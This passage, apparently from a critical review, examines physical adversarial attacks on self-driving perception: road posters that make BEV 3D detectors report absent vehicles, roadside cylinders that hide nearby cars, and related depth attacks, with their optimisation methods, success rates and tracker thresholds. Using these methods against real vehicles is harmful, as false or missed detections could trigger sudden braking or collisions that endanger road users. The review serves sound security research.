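On these figures, attacks on detection damaged depth about three times as much as attacks on depth damaged detection. This asymmetry may be real, but the factor of three is not a reliable estimate of its size, partly because the two percentages measure different things. The 17.1% is the relative increase in depth error, not a change in the car's distance, while the 5.6% is the share of mAP that the detectors lost. The attacks also differed in strength, since the detection loss pushed confidence towards zero while the depth loss targeted only a modest shift. One pair, DPT to SSD, accounted for more than a third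 of the total damage that depth attacks did to detection.

Other results in the paper make the transfer from detection to depth look less general. Five earlier attacks on detectors raised the average depth error by only about 0.3%. With both losses, BiTAA raised it by about 6%, less than the 17.1% from attacking detection alone. This may be because the depth loss held the depth shift near its target, while the detection-only attack left depth free to change. The combined attack lowered mAP from 74.68% to 15.03% in the table but to 6.05% in the text. The paper's later tests of the full method give 15.35%, so the table's figure is probably correct.

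Zhang and colleagues also printed the pattern for a 1:30 scale model Audi and photographed the car from four directions. The detector became less confident or mistook the car for objects such as an umbrella or a sink, and the depth maps changed over the bodywork. They reported no success rate for this test.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar spillover with a camouflage that covers a whole simulated vehicle. When optimised only against detectors, the camouflage scored 7.92 on their measure of depth error. Adding a depth network to the optimisation raised the score to 20.42 but weakened the attack on detection. The detector's average precision was 93.78% for the plain vehicle, 64.54% for this camouflage and 41.49% for the detection-only version.

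The team attribute this loss to conflict between the two networks' gradients. When they adjusted the gradients to reduce the conflict before combining them, average precision fell to 46.13% and the depth score rose to 56.68. A simple weighted sum had been enough for both of the manhole cover's tasks, possibly because the cover only had to work on a flat surface at close range, while the camouflage had to work from all around the vehicle.

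## Road posters that make detectors report absent vehicles

The manhole cover made empty road look close or impassable. A creation attack on a 3D detector makes it report a vehicle, with a position, size and heading, where there is only tarmac. A team at Xi'an Jiaotong University published two linked studies of posters that do this when placed on the road. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Creating Attack Against Vision-Based BEV Space 3D Object Detection*, optimised the colours of a single poster directly. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, presented AdvRoad, which generates many different posters that resemble the road. They call the earlier poster AdvPoster and compare the two attacks under the same conditions.

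Like the manhole cover, these posters need no obstacle, so they don't depend on which traffic is present.

### How a flat pattern becomes a 3D box

Both studies attacked BEV detectors that use only cameras and do not measure height. BEVDet, one of the targets, estimates a depth for each pixel and uses it to place the pixel's features on a top-down grid. Where the grid contains features that accompanied vehicles in the training data, the rest of the network outputs a full 3D box and predicts its height along with its other properties. BEVFormer, another target, fills its grid without an explicit depth for each pixel, but it also predicts boxes from image features alone. If a poster produces features close enough to those of a car, the detector can report a box of normal car height on flat ground.

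A single image can't rule this out by geometry, because a point on the road and a nearer, higher point on the same line of sight fall on the same pixel. However, the poster covers much less of the image than a car would. Suppose it is 4 m long and lies between 7 and 11 m from a camera at height $H$. Its far edge lines up with the top of an upright board standing at its near edge, and the board's height is

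$$h=H\left(1-\frac{7}{11}\right)\approx 0.36H$$

With the camera 1.5 m above the road, the board would be about 55 cm high. The poster therefore has to make the detector report a whole car while reaching little higher in the image than that car's bumper would.

### Drawing the poster into the camera image

To optimise the poster, the program has to draw it as the camera would record it on the road. It picks a position and projects the poster's four corners into the image to find the pixels the poster covers. It then takes each pixel's colour from the matching point on the poster.

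A pixel gives a direction but no distance. The missing information comes from the poster's height, which must equal the height of the road. Let $c_z$ be the camera's height, $z_{\text{road}}$ the road's height, and $r_z$ the change in height along the pixel's line of sight for each metre of depth. The line meets the road at depth

$$d=\frac{z_{\text{road}}-c_z}{r_z}$$

The program uses this depth to find the pixel's point on the road, then colours the pixel by blending the poster colours nearest that point. Every step is differentiable, so gradients can pass from the detector's output back to the poster.

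Suryanto and colleagues got exact depths for their manhole cover from a simulator. In the AdvRoad study, Wang and colleagues used recordings of real streets and took the road's height from the bottom of the nearest labelled object. This should be accurate on level ground, but it would misplace the pattern where the road rises or falls between the object and the poster.

### One poster for many scenes

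Both attacks use EoT over camera frames and poster positions. The attacker solves

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{t\in T}\log p\big(y^{*}\mid R(x,\delta,t)\big)$$

where $x$ is an image from the training data, $t$ is a position on the road, $R$ draws the poster $\delta$ into the image, and $y^{*}$ is the false vehicle that the detector should report there. The nuScenes training set contains 28,130 frames, so a pattern that works against only one background adds little to the sum. Varying the position also exposes the optimisation to different distances and angles.

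A detector's ordinary loss adds up its errors on every object in the frame, so with real vehicles in the image, a single false vehicle would account for only part of the gradient. The team therefore masked out the real objects during optimisation and replaced their labels with false boxes at the poster.

DPatch had used similar labels to suppress detections, and Lee and Kolter suspected that these labels weakened the attack. The labels are not a drawback in a creation attack, because the attacker only wants a detection at the poster.

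### A generator and a search

AdvPoster looks like meaningless graffiti, so a driver might notice it. It is also a single fixed pattern, which a carmaker could train a detector to ignore. AdvRoad was an attempt to avoid both problems.

In its first stage, a generator network learns to turn a list of random numbers into a pattern. A second network learns to distinguish these patterns from photographs of real roads. The generator's loss falls when the second network classifies a pattern as real road and when the detector reports a vehicle at the poster. Once trained, the generator produces a different poster from each new list.

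The second stage starts from one of these posters and a particular scene. The program keeps the generator fixed and adjusts the list of random numbers to find a stronger pattern for that scene, testing it at random positions on the road. It limits how much the numbers can change so that the pattern stays similar to a road surface.

Most of AdvRoad's success depends on combining its two stages, generator training and search. On BEVDet-R50, which uses the ResNet-50 image network, posters straight from the generator succeeded in 23.4% of placements. Running the search with a generator trained only to imitate roads gave a success rate of 26.7%. Combining both full stages raised the rate to 62.6%, and a longer search raised it to 67.0%.

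The search makes AdvRoad much less general because it requires an image of the scene and the detector's gradients for every new poster. The 62.6% comes from posters tested on the same frames they were made for. For scenes the attacker has not seen, the comparable figure is 23.4%. This is an average over randomly generated posters, so an attacker who generated many and kept the best would probably do better. AdvPoster, by contrast, used one pattern for every frame and reached 91.0% on the same detector.

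AdvRoad can produce a poster for each of many scenes and detectors, but the main results do not show one finished poster working across them. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that AdvRoad generalises well to different detectors and scenes, and a review, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says it "generalizes across detectors and scenes".

Making the posters look like roads also lowers the attack's success rate. When the team trained the generator without the second network, the success rate on BEVDet-R50 rose from 62.6% to 80.3%. But the posters no longer resembled roads, and the generator produced nearly the same pattern from every list of random numbers.

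### Results on six detectors

Wang and colleagues tested three BEV designs from 2021 and 2022, once with a convolutional image network, ResNet-50 (R50), and once with a transformer, Swin-Tiny (SwinT). They digitally placed a 2 m by 4 m poster at two positions in each of 1,000 frames from the nuScenes validation set, giving 2,000 placements per test. The posters lay 7 to 10 m in front of or behind the recording car, clear of real objects.

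A placement counted as a success if the detector reported an object centred within a set distance of the poster's centre. The table gives success rates for the largest distance, 2.0 m.

| Detector | No poster | Random pattern | Vehicle photograph | AdvRoad | AdvPoster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet-R50 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 91.0% |
| BEVDet-SwinT | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% | 91.8% |
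| BEVDet4D-R50 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 86.9% |
| BEVDet4D-SwinT | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 92.7% |
| BEVFormer-R50 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 82.6% |
| BEVFormer-SwinT | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 83.9% |

The team call an error rate above 40% "catastrophic", but AdvRoad stayed below that on two of the six detectors.

BEVFormer had resisted the road patch meant to hide pedestrians, but AdvPoster made it report vehicles that were not there in more than 80% of placements. These results are compatible because a hiding patch has to affect objects elsewhere in the image, while a creation attack only has to supply false evidence where the false vehicle should appear. A detector that relies mainly on the pixels at an object's own position can therefore resist hiding patches and still be vulnerable to creation attacks.

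AdvRoad's success rate depends heavily on the tolerance. On BEVDet-R50, it falls from 62.6% at 2.0 m to 42.7% at 1.0 m and 23.3% at 0.5 m. On the two BEVFormer variants, it is below 9% at 0.5 m. Wang and colleagues argue that exact alignment matters little, because any false obstacle near the poster could be dangerous. This is reasonable for errors along the road, where 2 m changes only how soon the car would brake. The measure doesn't separate these from errors to the side, for which the argument is less convincing because a false car centred 2 m to one side could lie just outside the real car's path.

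Any detection with a confidence above 0.1 also counted as an object. Cheng and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.3 for their hiding attack, and some of the false vehicles counted here might not reach it. Without an attack, the six detectors had an mAP of only 26.7% to 36.3% on nuScenes, and all were small research models. The results do not show how a newer or larger detector would respond.

### How much of the effect is adversarial

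Random patterns hardly ever produced a false vehicle, except on BEVDet-R50, where they succeeded in 8.0% of placements. Most of the success of both attacks must therefore come from the optimised patterns rather than from having an unfamiliar rectangle on the road.

The vehicle photographs were ordinary pictures laid flat on the road. They were not optimised against a detector, but they contain visual features that the detectors learned to associate with vehicles. Across the six detectors, they succeeded in 25.3% of placements on average, compared with 48.8% for AdvRoad and 88.2% for AdvPoster.

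On BEVDet4D-R50, photographs scored almost as high as AdvRoad (45.1% against 49.1%), and the gap stayed small at the 0.5 m tolerance (14.9% against 17.7%). On BEVFormer-R50, however, photographs scored only 6.3%, while AdvRoad scored 44.5%. On BEVDet-R50, photographs scored 30.4%, higher than the 23.4% for posters made by the generator without the search, although making those posters required full knowledge of the detector.

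Comparing a poster's score with the photograph's shows how much an attacker gains from optimisation. The difference doesn't isolate the adversarial part of AdvRoad's score, because an AdvRoad poster doesn't contain a picture of a car. The gain is large on every detector with AdvPoster but sometimes small with AdvRoad. When it is small, AdvRoad's main advantage over a photograph is that drivers are less likely to notice it. The evidence for that advantage is limited, because the team measured visible change with LPIPS, a score that compares images using a neural network, and reported no test with human observers.

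A photograph laid flat looks squashed from a car, so the 25.3% may understate what an unoptimised picture can do. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) stretched pictures of cars so that they look upright from one viewpoint, as some pavement art does. They used one detector, YOLOv2, to search for the most effective shape, but did not optimise individual pixels. In CARLA, the pictures reached 100% success against each of four other 2D detectors, but only within about 6 to 9 m, depending on the detector. The study used simulated scenes and 2D boxes, which contain no distance, so it doesn't show that the pictures would make a BEV detector report a vehicle in the right place.

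### Other detectors, distances and a printed poster

To test transfer across models, Wang and colleagues used only posters from the first stage, since the search requires the target's gradients. They generated 500 posters on one detector, chose the ten that produced the most confident false detections, and tried them on the other five detectors.

When posters made on one of the four BEVDet and BEVDet4D variants were tested on another, the lowest success rate was 8.5%. Between these variants and BEVFormer, the rate fell as low as 2.4%, barely above the 1.2% to 1.5% recorded with no poster. The BEVDet family estimates a depth for every pixel and BEVFormer doesn't, so the team suggest that posters optimised on the two may emphasise different visual features. Posters transferred better between detectors that shared an image network. Those made on BEVDet-SwinT succeeded 25.5% of the time on BEVDet4D-SwinT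 but 10.5% on BEVDet4D-R50.

For an attacker without access to the target, these posters were not clearly better than a plain photograph, which scored 23.4% and 45.1% on the same two detectors.

The team also tested AdvRoad against BEVDet on KITTI. The attack succeeded most often when the poster was 9 to 10 m from the car. At shorter distances, part of the poster could fall outside the camera's view, and at longer distances it covered too few pixels. The team did not explain whether they reused posters made on nuScenes, so the result is better evidence that the method works on a second dataset than that individual posters transfer between datasets.

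For the physical test, the team built a platform with a front camera and a lidar. A camera-only detector depends on the properties of its camera, so they trained a new detector on their own recordings, using the lidar only to label objects. They then trained a generator against this detector and printed one of the generator's posters.

| Condition | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
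| Sunlight | 170 | 344 | 49.4% |
| Shade | 78 | 276 | 28.3% |
| Wrinkled poster | 103 | 256 | 40.2% |
| Poster partly covered | 92 | 210 | 43.8% |
| Indoors | 57 | 292 | 19.5% |

Changes in light affected the posters more than damage did. Wrinkles and partial covering usually moved the false box instead of removing it, which suggests that the effect comes from the whole pattern rather than one small part. Colour was the main weakness, because AdvRoad differs only slightly in colour from ordinary tarmac, and shade or a poor print can change those differences. The team found AdvPoster's vivid colours more robust. They did not test rain or darkness and expected both attacks to do poorly there.

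The printed poster evidently can cause false vehicle detections outside a simulation. The strength of the effect is less certain, because the team published no matching results for a plain or random poster and had trained the detector themselves for that setting. They also did not report how the successes were distributed over time.

### From a false box to the brakes

The order of those successes matters because a car doesn't normally brake for a single detection. A tracker first links detections across frames into moving objects, and the planner acts on those objects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a driving system would probably treat an object seen in only one or two frames as sensor noise, which is one reason they optimised over many positions.

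Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite recommended settings for such a tracker. At 30 frames per second, it would accept a new object after six consecutive detections and drop an existing one after 60 frames without a detection. *SlowPerception* (2024) describes the same kind of delay before a new object appears in the tracker's output, and notes that it helps filter out false detections. With the settings above, creating a false vehicle is in this respect easier than erasing a tracked pedestrian, because the false vehicle would have to be detected for only a fifth of a second, whereas the pedestrian would have to go undetected for two seconds.

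If each frame were an independent trial, AdvRoad's 62.6% success rate would give six successes in a row about 6% of the time, since $0.626^6\approx0.06$, and AdvPoster's 91.0% would give 57%. The real chances could be much higher, because neighbouring frames look alike and a poster that works in one will often work in the next. But AdvRoad's rate comes from posters adapted to single frames, and the team did not report how such a poster performed as the car moved.

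The car also crosses the tested range, from 10 to 7 m, in only 0.22 seconds (about six frames) at 50 km/h and 0.36 seconds (about 11 frames) at 30 km/h.

A tracker could reject a false vehicle detected in every frame if its box jumped about. Most of AdvRoad's false vehicles on BEVDet-R50 were more than half a metre from the poster's centre. A constant offset would not weaken the attack, but one that changed from frame to frame could look like implausible motion. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) used false lidar points to test a tracker that checks for such motion. The tracker accepted a series of false detections as an object on course to hit the car. The attacker in that test controlled where each false object appeared, but a poster gives only approximate control.

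Some detectors combine several frames before any tracking takes place. *CMS-Attack*, a 2026 paper on camera-lidar fusion, cites an earlier finding that combining frames partly reduces the effect of attacks on camera-based 3D detectors. BEVDet4D combines eight frames, yet AdvPoster succeeded against it in 86.9% and 92.7% of placements. It isn't clear whether the poster was also present in the earlier frames. If it was, those frames would have given the detector more false evidence rather than clean evidence to counter it.

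Persistent false detections can reach the tracker's output. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, filled simulated driving video with them and measured four trackers. With the YOLOv3 detector, the trackers' combined scores for finding objects and keeping their identities fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. The attack was much stronger than a poster because it digitally altered the whole image, frame by frame. With a single fixed perturbation, many of the false boxes were small and labelled as birds or chairs, which a car that tracks vehicles would often discard. A poster that produces a vehicle-sized box labelled as a vehicle would avoid this problem.

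*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete driving program in CARLA with a pattern on pedestrians' T-shirts, meant to make the car detect a stop sign rather than a vehicle. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two standing still with half the pattern each. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in its view, it stopped in up to half of the runs. The paper concludes that errors must persist to affect driving, but size also mattered, because the same pattern did stop the car when placed on an ordinary sign pole. A road poster can't keep pace with the car, though at 2 m by 4 m it is much larger than a T-shirt.

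AdvRoad's tests included neither a tracker nor a planner, so it is still unknown whether its posters would make a car brake. If a car travelling at 50 km/h detected the false vehicle from 10 m away and took a fifth of a second to accept it as real, it would have about 7 m left and would still be moving when it reached the poster half a second later. The main danger at that speed is sudden braking in front of another vehicle. A full stop before the poster is more plausible in slow traffic.

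## Roadside objects that disturb the detection of other vehicles

A road poster becomes less effective with distance partly because it lies flat. The 4 m poster that looked as tall as a 55 cm upright board from 7 m away would match a 25 cm board from 20 m. An upright flat panel avoids this problem, but it shows only half its width when turned 60° away from the camera and nothing when edge-on.

In *SABER* (CVPR 2026), Li, Xiang and colleagues optimised a cylinder 2 m high and 60 cm wide that makes BEV detectors miss or misplace a nearby vehicle. The cylinder does not touch the vehicle and, being solid, is visible from every side. The object in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) hid a car from a lidar detector but had to sit on the car's roof.

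### An inserted car

The closest earlier method, *Adv3D* (Li, Lian and Chen, 2023), added a whole extra car to the scene. It represented the car as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that can draw an object from any direction. It kept the car's shape fixed and optimised its colours to lower a detector's confidence in every object in view, using EoT over the car's position, heading and street scene. On the nuScenes validation set, six camera-only detectors lost between 43% and 61% of their mAP.

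The pattern caused only part of that loss. When Li, Lian and Chen inserted the same car in its ordinary colours, BEVDet's mAP fell from 0.307 to 0.234. The optimised colours lowered it to 0.132, so the ordinary car accounted for about 42% of the total fall. The car blocked the view of other objects, and correct detections of it counted as false ones because the labels did not include it.

BEVDet's mAP fell by more than 30% at every position and heading tested, which the team considered a valid attack. But the ordinary car alone had lowered mAP by 24% on average, so the optimised colours may have contributed little to the weakest of these results. The attack was stronger when the car was close or side-on and filled more of the image. In one of the paper's examples, objects disappear because their confidence drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and the picture shows only boxes above 0.6. At the lower thresholds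 used in several other studies, the detector would still have found them.

The effect carried over between models. Cars optimised on four other detectors lowered BEVDet's mAP to between 0.140 and 0.148, nearly as far as the car optimised on BEVDet itself did.

### Drawing one object in six cameras

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) criticise Adv3D in *The Meeseeks Mesh*, an earlier version of the SABER study, for incorrect perspective and for mishandling which objects hide which. Perspective matters to a BEV detector because the detector combines images from several cameras into one map. An object in the overlap between two of the six nuScenes cameras has a different shape in each image, as Zhu and colleagues noted when they tested patches there. If a program pasted the same flat picture into both images, no real object could match the result, and an attack that worked on those images might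 fail on a street.

SABER avoids this by starting from a 3D model. Let $v$ be a point on the object's surface and $p$ the object's position relative to the car carrying the cameras. In camera $i$, the point appears at pixel

$$u_i\sim K_i\big(R_i(v+p)+t_i\big)$$

Here $R_i$ and $t_i$ convert the position into that camera's coordinates, $K_i$ projects it onto the image, and $\sim$ means equal after dividing by depth. All six projections use the same $p$, so the views are consistent. As with the posters, the drawing step is differentiable, but the optimisation can now adjust the object's shape as well as its colours. For detectors that combine several frames, the program sets the position using the current frame and keeps the object there in the earlier ones.

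The program also has to work out when a vehicle would hide the cylinder from the camera. A cylinder at a vehicle's rear corner is visible when the vehicle is driving ahead, but the vehicle may hide it when coming the other way. Otherwise, the program would paint the cylinder over the vehicle, covering part of the target and showing the detector a pattern that should be hidden. SABER checks whether the two overlap in the image, then uses a view from above to check whether the vehicle is in front. If it is, a segmentation model traces the vehicle's outline and the program erases the hidden part of the cylinder. Because the check relies on labelled objects, an unlabelled wall or tree never hides the cylinder.

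### Three terms in the objective

In simplified form, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{g\in G}h_g(x')\;-\;\alpha\,\big|\hat b-b\big|\;+\;\beta\cos\big(F(x'),F(x)\big)$$

where $x'$ is the set of camera images with the object and $x$ the same set without it. The first term adds up the detector's vehicle scores $h_g$ over $G$, the part of the top-down map that the target vehicle occupies, so lowering it suppresses the correct detection. The second rewards a predicted box $\hat b$ that lies far from the true box $b$. The third measures how similar the detector's top-down features $F$ are with and without the object. Li and colleagues added it to disturb the whole map and produce false detections away from the target. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance.

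The first term causes most of the fall in BEVDet's mAP. With a plain cylinder beside the vehicles, the score was 0.2625. Optimising the cylinder with the first term alone lowered it to 0.1506, adding the second term lowered it to 0.1311, and adding the third lowered it to 0.1298. Li and colleagues take this last drop as confirmation that the third term produces false detections elsewhere. However, the drop is only 1% of the total fall, and mAP does not measure where in the scene the extra errors lie.

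A comparison with Adv3D in *The Meeseeks Mesh* also suggests that most of the damage stays near the target. BEVDet's average precision for cars was 0.153 with the cylinders and 0.173 with Adv3D's inserted cars. For roadside barriers, it was 0.451 with the cylinders and 0.230 with Adv3D. Li and colleagues present the limited damage to other classes as an advantage, although one of their stated aims was to confuse the detector about the whole scene.

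### Results on nuScenes

The team optimised one object for each of the three BEV designs that the road posters had targeted, BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer. They optimised the objects on the nuScenes training set and tested them on the 6,019 validation frames. The tests used 15 copies of the object, so the scores don't measure the effect of a single cylinder at the roadside.

The table gives mAP over the vehicle classes with plain and optimised cylinders in the same positions.

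| Detector | Occlusion ignored: plain | Occlusion ignored: optimised | Occlusion modelled: plain | Occlusion modelled: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.187 | 0.038 | 0.205 | 0.073 |
| BEVDet4D | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.216 | 0.085 |
| BEVFormer | 0.280 | 0.101 | 0.297 | 0.154 |

When occlusion was modelled, the optimised colours and shape lowered the detectors' scores by 48% to 64% relative to the plain cylinder. When occlusion was ignored, the drop was 64% to 80%, which is a good reason to distrust results from attacks that paste an object over everything in front of it.

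Li and colleagues also report average precision for cars at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, which they describe as distances from the sensor. In the nuScenes scoring rules, these are the largest allowed distances between the centres of the predicted and true boxes. On that definition, the results help to distinguish misplaced cars from missing ones. BEVDet's score fell by 72% at the 0.5 m tolerance and by 41% at 4 m. Some of the loss therefore came from cars being detected no more than a few metres out of place, but many cars were either missed or placed more than 4 m from their true positions.

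The attack also worked on a newer detector, GeoBEV (2025), which uses lidar during training but only cameras at inference. With occlusion modelled, its mAP across all classes fell from 0.391 beside plain cylinders to 0.226 beside optimised ones.

Transfer between models was uneven. An object optimised on BEVDet lowered BEVFormer's mAP by 17%, compared with 51% for an object optimised on BEVFormer itself. The BEVFormer object lowered BEVDet's mAP by 29%, compared with 51% for the BEVDet object.

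### The plain cylinder as a control

The plain cylinder makes these results easier to interpret than most in this field. A 2 m pillar beside a car will often hide part of it, and a detector may have trouble with any large object that was not in its training data. The study's tests on BEVDet without occlusion handling give some idea of how much each factor matters.

| Object near the vehicles | mAP |
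|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Plain cylinder | 0.263 |
| Optimised shape, plain colour | 0.252 |
| Plain shape, optimised colours | 0.136 |
| Optimised shape and colours | 0.130 |

The plain cylinder accounts for about a quarter of the total fall. Optimising only its colours cuts the score almost in half. Obstruction can't explain this difference, because the two cylinders have the same outline and so hide the same parts of each vehicle.

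Unfamiliarity is harder to rule out. A grey pillar is as out of place as a coloured one but much less conspicuous. In Woo and Lee's aerial tests, random strips around a car caused more than half of the fall in mAP, so a cylinder covered in random colours would be a stricter control.

A lower mAP can also come from the detector reporting the cylinder itself as an object. The study's attack success rate counts only vehicles, so it is the fairest single measure of how many the pattern hides. The rate is the percentage drop in vehicles detected when the optimised object replaces the plain one. A vehicle counts as detected if a predicted box overlaps it enough, even if the label is wrong. In *The Meeseeks Mesh*, the rate on BEVDet at the second-loosest overlap setting was 61.3% with occlusion ignored and 44.7% with it modelled.

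### Distance and earlier frames

Moving the cylinder away from the vehicle had little effect on the attack's success rate. Li and colleagues optimised the cylinder at a gap of 0.5 m and tested it on BEVDet at gaps from 0.1 to 3 m. The success rate was 45.2% at 0.1 m, 43.6% at 2 m and 40.4% at 3 m. The cylinder doesn't need to be almost touching the vehicle, but these tests can't show at what distance the attack stops working.

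The distance between the target vehicle and the camera car mattered much more. The success rate was 36.6% for vehicles within 20 m, 78.1% between 20 and 40 m, and 92.9% between 40 and 60 m. The attack was weakest at close range, where missing a vehicle leaves the least time to react, although Li and colleagues call the results consistent across distances. Distant vehicles occupy few pixels and are already harder to detect, so a small disturbance may be enough to make the detector miss them. The attack therefore seems more likely to delay a detection than to prevent it until a collision. At 50 km/h, a car would cover the last 20 m to a stationary vehicle in about 1.4 seconds.

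BEVDet4D combines several frames. When occlusion was ignored, the success rate against it was 32.1%, about half the rate against BEVDet, and *The Meeseeks Mesh* attributes this to the extra frames. When occlusion was modelled, the two rates were almost equal, at 44.1% and 44.7%. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) found that adding benign frames from other moments can weaken an attack, but the earlier frames in SABER are not benign because they also contain the cylinder.

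### How independent the object is from traffic

SABER meets part of the definition of obstacle independence. The same object has to work beside any vehicle in the dataset, so the attacker doesn't need to know which car will be there. But in the main tests, the program looked up each vehicle's labelled 3D box and put a cylinder beside one of its corners. A real attacker has no labels for future traffic and would have to predict where a vehicle will be to within a few metres. That is plausible for a parking space or a queue at a traffic light, but much less plausible for moving traffic.

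The earlier version of the study includes a fairer test of independence, in which the team placed the objects at random. The success rate on BEVDet was 17.5% with one object per image, 30.0% with three, 40.1% with five and 79.3% with ten, rising as more objects landed near a vehicle. The team ignored occlusion in this test, which may have inflated the results. Even ten plain pillars lowered mAP from 0.309 to 0.215, so the pillars are a serious obstruction in themselves. Li and colleagues list the poor performance under random placement as a limitation.

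Adv3D is more independent in this respect because it placed its car at random positions, regardless of the surrounding traffic. However, the car is a much larger object and blocks more of the view.

### The printed object

For the physical test, Li and colleagues made a printed version with the plain shape and optimised only its colours. In a digital check, this version lowered BEVDet's mAP to 0.137, close to the original's 0.130. They did not have a car with six cameras, so they put one camera on a tripod and photographed the scene from six positions. This gives the detector views in the right directions, but it works only if nothing moves between photographs.

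The team present example scenes with the plain and printed objects but do not report a success rate. The printed object shifted the boxes of nearby vehicles and sometimes removed them. In one scene, the detector reported an extra car when the object faced one way and mistook the object for two pedestrians when it was turned in place, so a solid shape does not guarantee the same effect from every side. The attack was weaker than in simulation, mainly because printing altered the colours.

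In one example, the detector's output changed in the left-hand camera's view although the object was visible only on the right. The object could not have hidden anything in the left-hand image, so it must have affected the output through the features the cameras share. This is only one scene, but it is more informative than a missed car directly behind the pillar. The examples show that the effect can survive printing, but not how often it does or whether it would last while a car drove past.

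### The claim about context

On the project's website, Li and colleagues claim that the attack manipulates "contextual reasoning about object co-occurrence" and suggests "significant dataset deficiencies". Their experiments support the narrower claim that pixels beside a vehicle can determine whether a BEV detector finds it. Saha and colleagues had already found something similar in a 2D detector, using a patch in the corner of the image.

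If a detector relied heavily on co-occurrence, the tendency of things such as cars and roads to appear together, any strange object beside a car should disrupt detection. But BEVDet kept 85% of its mAP with a grey pillar at a car's corner, and some of the loss must have come from the pillar blocking the car. Most of the damage came from colours optimised against BEVDet, and those colours needn't correspond to anything the network learned about ordinary streets.

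A simpler explanation is that BEVDet places image features in its BEV map by estimated depth, so a strong pattern could put misleading features where the vehicle stands. This could happen even if the network had learned nothing about which objects belong together. It would also fit the gradual decline as the cylinder moved away, although the study did not test it separately.

The most suggestive evidence for learned associations is that the object optimised against BEVFormer developed a texture resembling pedestrians. *The Meeseeks Mesh* suggests that the detector may have learned wrong associations between pedestrians and vehicles. However, a cylinder of this size has roughly the proportions of a standing person, so pedestrian features may simply have been the easiest to produce on it. A more direct test would be to place ordinary pedestrians beside cars and measure how often the detector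 misses the cars. Testing the claim about the dataset would require comparing copies of the same detector trained on different street scenes.

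## How the attacks hold up when traffic, viewpoint or model changes

Like the SABER cylinder, the other attacks depend on their surroundings, but each team varied some conditions in its tests and kept others fixed.

| Attack | Task | What varied in testing | What stayed fixed | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road patch by Cheng and colleagues | 3D detection, hiding | Passing traffic, new pedestrians in the simulator, distance and rotation of the patch | The place and the detector | Digital, simulated, and printed with a still camera |
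| AdvRM by Liu and colleagues | Depth | Obstacles and their class, one or three pedestrians, the depth network | The street, the patch's position and, in nearly all tests, the 12 m distance | Digital, and a scale model |
| Manhole cover by Suryanto and colleagues | Depth and segmentation | Street position, distance | The networks the cover was made for | Simulated |
| AdvPoster | 3D detection, creation | Street scenes, two positions in each | The detector, a range of 7 to 10 m | Digital, in the comparison with AdvRoad |
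| AdvRoad | 3D detection, creation | Position, and in separate tests the detector, light and damage | In the main test, the scene each poster was made for | Digital, and printed |
| SABER | 3D detection, hiding | Street scenes, vehicles, distance, the detector | In the main tests, a place beside a labelled vehicle | Digital, and printed without a success rate |

Only AdvPoster and SABER showed one finished pattern working on one detector in street recordings not used in the optimisation. Both results are digital. The BEVFusion patch and AdvRM affected new traffic, but only in places the attacker already knew.

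There is less evidence on how the attacks hold up when the number of objects changes. Of the attacks in the table, only the BEVFusion patch and AdvRM used one pattern against the perception of several real objects. In the AdvRM tests, only pedestrians appeared in groups. Liu and colleagues inserted cars and roadblocks one at a time because these usually appear alone in a lane, so their results don't show what happens when a van and a cyclist share a lane. SABER affected many vehicles in its main tests, but with many cylinders.

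The flat patterns worked mostly within about 12 m of the camera, and the manhole cover worked only at about 2.4 m. But SABER succeeded most often beyond 40 m.

Most of the attacks lost much of their effect when the model changed, although the inserted car in the Adv3D study was an exception. AdvRM patches had almost no effect on other depth networks, and AdvRoad posters were often no more effective than an ordinary photograph of a car. SABER objects kept between a third and just over half of their effect when transferred between BEVDet and BEVFormer.

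### Why the road-patch results seem to conflict

AdvRM changed the distances predicted by all eight depth networks tested, but Cheng and colleagues' road patch hardly affected five of seven 3D detectors. BEVFormer was one of those five, yet road posters later made two versions of it detect vehicles that were not there.

The task explains part of this. A depth network outputs a number for every pixel, so even a slight disturbance changes its score. A detector either reports a box or doesn't, so if a patch lowers its confidence in a pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.6, the box may remain and mAP may not change. The resistant detectors could therefore have been disturbed without losing any objects. But the task can't explain everything, because the two BEVFusion detectors lost much of their mAP on the same task as the other five.

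The attack's goal may matter less than the earlier comparison of hiding and creation attacks suggested. SABER, a hiding attack, cut BEVFormer's mAP for vehicles from 0.297 to 0.154 using cylinders about half a metre from their targets, so BEVFormer does not resist hiding attacks in general.

This suggests that the distance between the pattern and the intended error matters more than whether the attack hides or creates an object. AdvRM fits this, since the obstacles in its main tests stood at the patch's far edge. The patch at the traffic light had to hide all detected objects in the scene, wherever they were. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because SABER also used upright objects and 15 copies of them.

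The scenes used for optimisation are a less likely cause. Cheng and colleagues optimised and tested their patch at the same traffic light, which should be easier than making one poster work in unfamiliar streets, yet BEVFormer resisted the patch and was fooled by the poster. The poster's larger training set may have helped produce a stronger pattern, so the choice of scenes can't be ruled out.

The model version could also matter, because BEVFormer can be built with different image networks and the poster study used two small ones. Neither team tried the other's attack. A direct test would run both attacks on the same trained network while moving a pedestrian away from the patch in small steps. Until someone does this, the resistance of the five detectors is evidence only about one hiding method at one traffic light, since a stronger optimisation might have found a patch that worked.

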